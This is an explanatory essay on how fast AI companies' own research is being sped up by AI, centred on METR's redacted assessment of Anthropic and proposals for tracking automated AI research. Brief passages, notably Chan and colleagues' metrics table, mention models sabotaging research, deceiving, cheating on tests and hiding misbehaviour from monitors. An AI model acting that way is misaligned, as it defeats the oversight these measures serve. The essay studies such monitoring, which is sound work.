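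- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines.
- People may generate code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other.
- They may write more code than their research needs because it has become fun.

The last of these undermines the whole method, which treats the time people spend on code as a sign of its value. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so their choices weren't a reliable guide to value.

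If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy as the old, which is the middle of METR's range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to about 2.1-fold. If half of the remaining code is also worthless, the gain is only 1.5-fold. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely and puts the gain from coding agents at about 2.5-fold, though he says others at METR disagree. The true figure could be higher if AI helps with more than code. If it made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

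### What did Anthropic's staff mean by fourfold?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a much lower estimate in April, before Anthropic published the eightfold figure. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain at about 1.55-fold, or 1.75-fold for research engineering alone. Greenblatt describes this as a guess with low confidence and low precision.

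His main objection to the fourfold figure is that nobody outside Anthropic knew what it measured. It could mean AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean AI is as useful as four times as many employees, which is much less useful because forty people can't usually finish in a week what ten can finish in a month. Or it could mean last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

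The last of these is what METR's survey called speed, and it can be much larger than the gain in value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours and produces what would have taken 160 hours without AI. If 100 of those 160 hours would have gone into dashboards and extra checks that hardly matter, the researcher did 60 hours' worth of valuable work in 40 hours. The gain in speed was fourfold, but the gain in value was 1.5-fold.

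Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. That is second-hand evidence, and he might have been talking mostly to people who agree with him. He said that if he believed the fourfold claim in the strong sense, he would expect AI to automate coding fully in about 1.3 years instead of four. A large change in his forecast therefore depends on how Anthropic defined a survey question that it hadn't published in full.

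Kwa's estimate is better documented than Greenblatt's, since readers can change each assumption and see how the result changes. But it is based on an eightfold figure that comes from counting lines of code, and a small amount of wordy or pointless code would be enough to close most of the gap between the two estimates.

### Code, people and progress

Code volume is a count of lines, while individual speed is how much faster people would have to work without AI to get as much done. Even a reliable figure for individual speed wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, because the pace of research also depends on computing power. A researcher who thinks of experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for the chips to run them.

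Greenblatt suggests that research progress rises roughly with

(individual speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

and that research accounts for about two thirds of all AI progress. The other third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. The table applies this to the estimates above while keeping computing power the same.

| Estimate | Individual speed | Pace of research | Pace of AI progress overall |
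|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's first formula | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, taken literally | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

If either Kwa or Greenblatt is right, eight times as much code corresponds to progress between 20% and 50% faster. The exponents are guesses as well. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible alternatives to 0.55. With those values, the last figure in the table could be between 1.3 and 2.1.

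A rising pace also doesn't show that AI caused it. Kwa estimates that companies' computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. So when METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, it still had to ask how much of the increase was due to Claude.

For the last column, Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress due to AI. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic was seeing. By Greenblatt's formula, a doubling requires employees to work only about 5.3 times as fast, so a company that already had a fourfold gain would be close. The fourfold figure and the April report are easier to reconcile if Anthropic didn't take the figure literally. Anthropic might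 also have had a different model of how research speeds up, but it hadn't published one.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A doubling was also a threshold in Anthropic's safety assessment, so the company had a reason not to find one. But large claims usually help a company with investors, customers and job applicants. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that investors worry about the return. Anthropic and OpenAI may be under more pressure than Google. Alberto describes them in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* as start-ups that need AI to become a business, while Google's existing business can subsidise AI for years. Anthropic also sells its coding agent to other companies, so saying that Claude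 writes most of Anthropic's code is good advertising.

Safety rules can give companies a reason to understate their progress. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for several kinds of risk, including AI that does machine-learning research, and describes the precautions that go with them. Under such a policy, a company that reports a large speed-up may have to add safeguards or delay a release, and it may also attract regulation. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

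Whether a statement goes against a company's interest therefore depends on where the company makes it. A modest figure in a sales pitch or an alarming one in a safety report deserves more weight than a large figure in a sales pitch or a reassuring one in a safety report. Anthropic's June article is harder to judge because it both promotes Claude's abilities and argues that the world should be able to slow AI development. Large numbers support both aims, but they could also lead to restrictions on Anthropic.

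### Did Google DeepMind contradict itself?

Google's October finding was that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* explains that the October finding draws on a survey of 12 senior staff and on the company's internal index of Gemini's abilities. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, but Google attributed that to more investment and computing power. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked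 out why training runs had gone wrong.

Google could easily have missed a modest speed-up, because it had about six months of data. In the invented index with a new model every two months, a 30% rise would take about eight models, or sixteen months, to distinguish from noise.

AI can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. But Kavukcuoglu did connect self-improvement with faster development, although Google's report had credited Argon's unusually good result to something else. DeepMind released three more models between the report and the interview, so he may have had newer evidence that he didn't share. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect.

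Google's leaders had also given different accounts in October. In the week the report came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Later that month Pichai said it was still "pretty far from the end state". Both could be right, since Brin was talking about the start of a process and Pichai about its end, but neither said how fast it was moving.

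The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions. It is convenient for a company to conclude in a safety report that there was no significant speed-up, and to tell a story about self-improvement when investors are nervous. The safety report is still much better evidence, because it includes a measurement that could have come out differently.

How much the statements matter depends on the size of the possible speed-up. Suppose Google would report no significant acceleration with probability 0.95 if there were none, 0.6 if research had sped up by 30%, and 0.1 if its pace had doubled. Suppose also that its chief would praise self-improvement with probability 0.9 if AI had sped up research and 0.7 if it hadn't. After both statements, a reader who began with a 30% chance of a 30% speed-up and a 70% chance of none would lower the 30% to 26%. If the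 possible speed-up were a doubling instead, the reader would lower it to about 5%.

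## What did outside investigators find when a company let them in?

In 2026 Anthropic came fairly close to allowing an outside check that didn't rely on data Anthropic had picked. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined the company's internal records to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

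### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the investigators the test scores of unreleased models and figures on how much computing power it used for training and how efficiently it used its chips and training data. They also saw headcounts, code volumes, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Zvi reports that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

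METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR could reach its own conclusions and publish the main ones, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

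### A steeper line

The main surviving evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, which Anthropic links to Epoch AI's public data. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the public index because few results connect the internal tests to the public ones.

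To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one for the earlier models and one for the later ones. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, so a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

METR found a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An interval like that allows for noise in the scores but not for every decision the analysts make, such as which models to include. When METR varied those decisions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Almost all versions still came out at around two, according to the podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

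METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the people who worked on the project came to hold this view, though not all.

Anthropic itself had reported in the spring that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was one point above the line, well within the noise. It did not directly affect the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set records and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

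In the autumn, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure, 1.9, was higher than the Haiku report's because METR included newer, unreleased models. All three figures lie within METR's interval, so they could equally reflect a further acceleration over a couple of months or be three estimates of the same pace.

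### Why the unreleased models mattered

A single large jump can raise a slope ratio even if the pace never changes, because the second line must be steeper to fit the higher scores. Mythos Preview looked like such a jump. The table again uses the invented index that gains 14 points a year, and shows how far above the old trend the newest model would be in two cases.

| Date | One jump of 6 points in April 2026 | Pace doubled in October 2025 |
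|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 6 | 10.5 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 14 |

In April the two cases differ by one point, too little to distinguish from noise. By October they differ by eight points. If an analyst drew a line from the old trend in October 2025 through the three readings in the middle column, it would rise by about 21 points a year, giving a slope ratio of 1.5 even though the only change was the jump.

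The newest models are therefore the ones that can show whether progress jumped once or changed pace lastingly, and Anthropic hadn't released them. METR had scores for three, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. From the public models alone, it was reasonable to conclude that progress had jumped at Mythos Preview and was otherwise steady. The internal models scored too far above the old trend to fit that explanation.

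The scores could fit a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. The philosopher Toby Ord also allowed for a jump, reasoning that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. He got a pace of only 1.4 times the old one.

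This seems to conflict with METR's statement that it is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but both could be right. A company's computing power might triple every year while it trains several models of the same size before a much larger one. The larger model could be exactly on the long-run compute trend, while the models just before it were below it. Scores would then jump even though computing power kept growing at the same rate. dprkay suggests that something like this might explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

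The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as the corrected answer. But that doesn't help anyone choose between 1.4 and 1.9 from the graph.

The graph also gives a rare glimpse of how far a company's private models are ahead of its public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. METR's trend line now rises by about 29 points a year, so that lead is worth about three weeks. On this evidence, Anthropic wasn't hiding models that were many months ahead. Model 4 scored higher still, but it was also newer.

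### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, AI would account for 12 of the 15 extra points. Without AI the company would still gain 18 points a year, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. The table repeats this calculation for the other paces that METR and Ord consider plausible, and for a case in which AI caused only half of the increase.

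| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up from AI, if it caused 80% of the increase | Speed-up from AI, if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

(These figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.)

The public evidence for the 80% is circumstantial. The line turns upward in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot, and one described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier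 in the year.

The acceleration began in the same month as its proposed cause, which is a little too soon for that cause to explain it. A model that makes researchers faster can't improve the next model until they have learned to use it and then finished a training run, which takes months. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

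The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much more of the acceleration to rising spending and other inputs. Inputs could explain a doubling of the pace only if they had started growing faster than before. Anthropic's spending was already growing very quickly before October 2025, and its index rose at a fairly steady pace then, presumably because each improvement was harder to find than the last. If spending had kept growing at the same rate, the index should have kept rising at about the same pace.

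METR ruled that out for the computing power used in training, but the public version doesn't settle it for everything else. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can therefore tell that at least one insider preferred a different explanation from METR's, but not what it was or how METR answered it.

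Some of the increase could also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as one would expect in that case. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, the industry's earlier progress may look faster than it was. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the check convinced him that the result was right.

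There is another reason to doubt that catching up explains the latest scores. By the summer Claude Fable 5 held the record on Epoch AI's public index, so Anthropic had no released model left to catch up with, yet its internal models kept improving quickly. (Its rivals may have had better unreleased models too, of course.)

The 80% figure is best treated as an opinion, but it deserves some weight because the people who hold it have seen much more of the evidence than anyone who might disagree. The public evidence supports an estimate about as precise as "a majority", and even that depends on trusting METR's interpretation of the evidence that isn't public.

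### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain in productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. By Greenblatt's rough formula, if everyone at Anthropic really worked 12 times as fast and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 3.9 times as fast and overall AI progress nearly three times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI progressed 1.7 times as fast, which would require staff to work only about 3.5 times as fast. That is more than the 2.5-fold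 gain that Kwa (2026) estimated for the spring, but the models had improved since then.

So the polls are a poor guide to the size of the effect, though they agree with the index about its direction. METR describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but answers that span a twelvefold range are also consistent with many other estimates.

### What the index may miss

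METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the AECI consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A slower baseline makes the acceleration look larger. If the old pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be 1.45 times as fast instead of 1.9. METR's summary appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

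It may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes grown less than the models' effects in the real world. For example, scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems. An index can miss this progress if few of its questions are as hard as the problems the models are solving.

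Nobody can yet say whether messier work at Anthropic has sped up as much as the index. OpenAI's figures on its agents suggest that reliability at real tasks can lag far behind benchmark scores. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same detail and quality, so there is less to compare with OpenAI's figures.

### Just under two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

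In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a best estimate of a little under two and suspected that this was too high, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR used figures in the private one to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

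Although 1.97 is less than 2, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, because measurements of this kind are uncertain by at least several tenths and can't show which side of two the company was on. Someone who read only the public wording would have assumed the company was still some distance below two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which partly justifies the wording, but the public version could have included both the estimate and that belief.

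METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the same part of the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the case rested substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published,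 including internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do research entirely on its own. The autumn assessment found something very like that, a doubling of Anthropic's pace that a company waiting for full automation as its warning sign would have missed. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge, and that Claude couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

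Anthropic has since changed its position. According to Rodriguez, the company says in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do about them. If the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic's claim goes a little further than METR's central figures, because an 80% share of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7. But nobody can measure the share precisely enough to base a safety decision on that difference.

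### What readers have to take on trust

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, writing that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had decided correctly, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

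The argument has some force. If AI really has made Anthropic's research much faster, a detailed description of how would be about the most useful document a competitor could read. But the argument applies just as well to causes other than AI, such as a hiring strategy or a better source of training data, which would also be worth hiding. The redactions therefore remove evidence on both sides of the dispute, especially evidence about causes.

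METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

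There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had criticised Anthropic twice on this subject, so it was willing to disagree with its host. Zvi notes that its team also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR had reasoned that research gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on computing power, so a marked speed-up would need a remarkable increase in something else. Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now says he was seriously wrong. METR and Greenblatt could still be mistaken, but because they changed their minds, they are less likely to have found only what they were looking for.

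Readers have to trust METR most on its forecast for the next year. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it warned of a significant risk that progress could accelerate further. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its current understanding is right. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside experts on chips or training data can't check it for mistakes.

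They can only look for bottlenecks elsewhere. dprkay points out that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their use between July 10 and August 15, and the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. Cheaper models would postpone the limit, perhaps by months.

McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress. That could fill some of the gaps, though the company would again decide what to leave out. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that members of Congress ask to see the full METR report.

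## What would it take to measure AI progress well, and who could do it?

METR's investigation of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks and ended with Anthropic removing most of the best evidence. To follow AI progress properly, somebody would have to do similar work at every leading company, repeat it often enough to catch a change of pace, and publish results that others could check. That would take tasks too hard for current models, human results for comparison, access to unreleased models, a fixed reporting schedule, data on inputs, and people who can interpret all this quickly. Each of these exists somewhere, at least in part, but nobody has combined them.

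### Longer tasks and more staff

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, but measuring today's models requires tasks that take weeks. Timing people on 30 month-long tasks would occupy 120 professionals for a month. Their 19,000 hours of work would cost nearly $3 million at $150 an hour. If horizons double every four months, tasks that were the right length when METR started preparing them could also be too short six months later, when horizons would be almost three times as long.

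Money probably isn't the main obstacle. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. But its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

The shortage of staff also limits how many models METR can test. Testing each one takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check for cheating. METR skips some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The delay itself does little harm, since horizons that double every four months grow by only about 8% in two weeks.

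*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark whose scores companies quote when they release a model. Companies could also give these organisations their private tests to run on rivals' models without revealing the questions. To keep the testers independent, none of them should depend on a single funder, and AI companies should have no seats on their boards.

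Independent testers would still have to wait for companies to give them the models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. At the pace METR found in October, about 29 points a year, Anthropic's best models gain more than three points on its index in six weeks.

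*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing power they use for pre-training, the first main stage of training. Outsiders can estimate this amount from spending, but they can't estimate how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and its own AI agents. Without this breakdown, they can't tell whether faster progress comes from better research or a bigger budget.

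### Scores on a calendar

Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra wants AI companies to publish their highest internal scores on key skills such as hacking and software engineering at regular intervals, for example every three months. These scores would cover unreleased models, so companies could no longer wait for a convenient moment to reveal their progress.

The timetable would prevent the company from lengthening the gap between reports when it had something to hide, and the scores would include models the public can't use. But the reports wouldn't necessarily reveal a change of pace sooner than public releases would. In the invented index where the pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28, detecting the doubling would take three quarterly reports, or nine months. Someone watching a company that released a new model every two months would need eight months. Monthly reports would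 cut the wait to six months, but only if each one covered a new model.

Asking for the *highest* score has a drawback, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. If ten equally good versions of a model take a test with noise of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high. With a hundred versions, it will be about 5 points too high. A company would therefore seem to improve if it tested more versions. It could avoid this by testing the top-scoring version again and reporting the second score.

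Cotra also wants to know what share of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, since people then have little part in either step. This share can't be worked out from the figures companies like to quote. If AI writes 80% of the changes and reviews 60%, it could do both for anywhere from 40% to 60% of them. Google DeepMind's figure for code changes that agents handled entirely on their own, 11.9%, is perhaps the closest one published. More generally, Cotra wants to know how much authority companies are giving AI over higher-level decisions.

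She also suggests that companies run randomised trials when they introduce new AI tools to their own staff. A company could, for instance, give a new model to half its teams a month before the others. That would reduce the problem in METR's second trial, where programmers held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. But a month is short for research, and a company that thought the model was very useful might not want half its staff to wait.

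### Fourteen measures of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose a much longer list of 14 metrics to measure how far AI has taken over AI research, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still understand and control the work. The table lists the metrics, with the authors' ratings of how feasible each one is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | What it would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
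|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well models do tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas to test | High | Low |
| 2. Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same research tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often the company's monitoring catches a model told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
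| 4. Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Computing efficiency | How much less computing power it takes to reach the same score than a year ago | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps with each kind of work | High | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as whether to launch a large training run | Low to moderate | High |
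| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects | How much of AI's output is faulty, and when people find the faults | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by models to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Researchers | Their number and seniority, and how widely their performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
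| 12. Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a percentage of all research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permissions | What AI may do without a person's approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Research tests and staff surveys are the easiest metrics for companies to publish, but they also have the best-documented weaknesses. The more informative metrics tend to be harder to collect or more secret. For example, if AI agents were taking over research, a company would probably spend a growing share of its computing power on running them internally. But if it published the figures that track this (Metric 12), rivals could learn how much computing power the company has and how productively it uses it.

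Most of the metrics are ambiguous alone and become clearer in combination. Suppose a company spends $7 billion on computing for research and $3 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 70%. The next year it spends $17 billion on computing and the same $3 billion on the rest, so the share rises to 85%. The rise could come from machines replacing researchers or from bigger training runs. If metric 12 showed that bigger training runs accounted for $9 billion of the extra $10 billion, automation would explain little of the rise.

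Even headcount could be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive. A company might therefore keep hiring more researchers until it needed hardly any.

The relationship between automation and pace could also change abruptly as the last tasks are automated. If AI does 95% of the work 100 times faster and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed, the whole project goes about 17 times as fast. If AI then takes over the last 5% as well, the project goes 100 times as fast, so automating only five more percentage points of the work raises the pace about sixfold. Many of the metrics are lagging indicators, so they would record that last step only after it had happened.

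Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the results or collect some of the data, for example by running the staff surveys.

### Who should see the figures?

A company could publish its figures, give them to someone who publishes only an industry total, report them confidentially to a government, or let outside evaluators in to look for themselves.

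In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, for three reasons. Companies would learn from each other's methods, which they find hard to share privately. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI than company employees do, could join the debate. And readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but all three reasons also apply to measuring the pace of AI progress.

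The case against publishing is that it may help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. I think this is a much stronger reason to withhold a description of how a company got faster than to withhold a quarterly score. Rivals would mostly learn from the score that the company got faster, though that might be enough to make them hurry.

Cotra doubts that an industry-wide figure would protect individual companies as intended, because there are so few of them. Suppose AI handles 20%, 30% and 70% of code changes without human help at three companies, and an aggregator publishes the average, 40%. The company at 70% can calculate that its two rivals average 25%, but the public can't see that one company is far ahead, which is the situation that worries Cotra most. Publishing the highest figure too would reveal the gap but make the leader easier to identify.

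A government agency could instead collect the data in confidence, as central banks do from financial institutions. It could demand details that no company would publish and require every company to answer the same questions. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop such a system, perhaps publishing industry-wide totals. They think metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13 are promising candidates for it.

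Cotra sees the appeal of giving the data only to a government agency, but she is sceptical. Nobody has yet settled which indicators matter or how to read them, and she thinks a small agency with few technical staff would struggle to work this out quickly or to sound a convincing alarm. She compares it to governments trying to contain COVID-19 when nobody else had the key data on its spread. Her objection would be weaker if experts agreed on a few standard measures, as they have in banking, where supervisors can do much of their work in private because they already know which ratios to check.

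Evaluators inside a company can ask questions that nobody thought of in advance. METR worked from outside on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had to send the companies questions with an obvious link to the risk it was studying. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post by Cotra, explains that METR couldn't ask something as open as how a company trains its models. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group within METR could discuss all the information, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could see it.

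Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and so missed problems that arose earlier in development. (Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer.)

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to bank examiners. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that the arrangement is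 far less independent than the rules for bank examiners require, since the company decides who gets access.

Anthropic's first official embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Leaders of the major laboratories have signed an accord at the White House committing them to external auditors. But the companies still have a lot of control over what outsiders see and publish.

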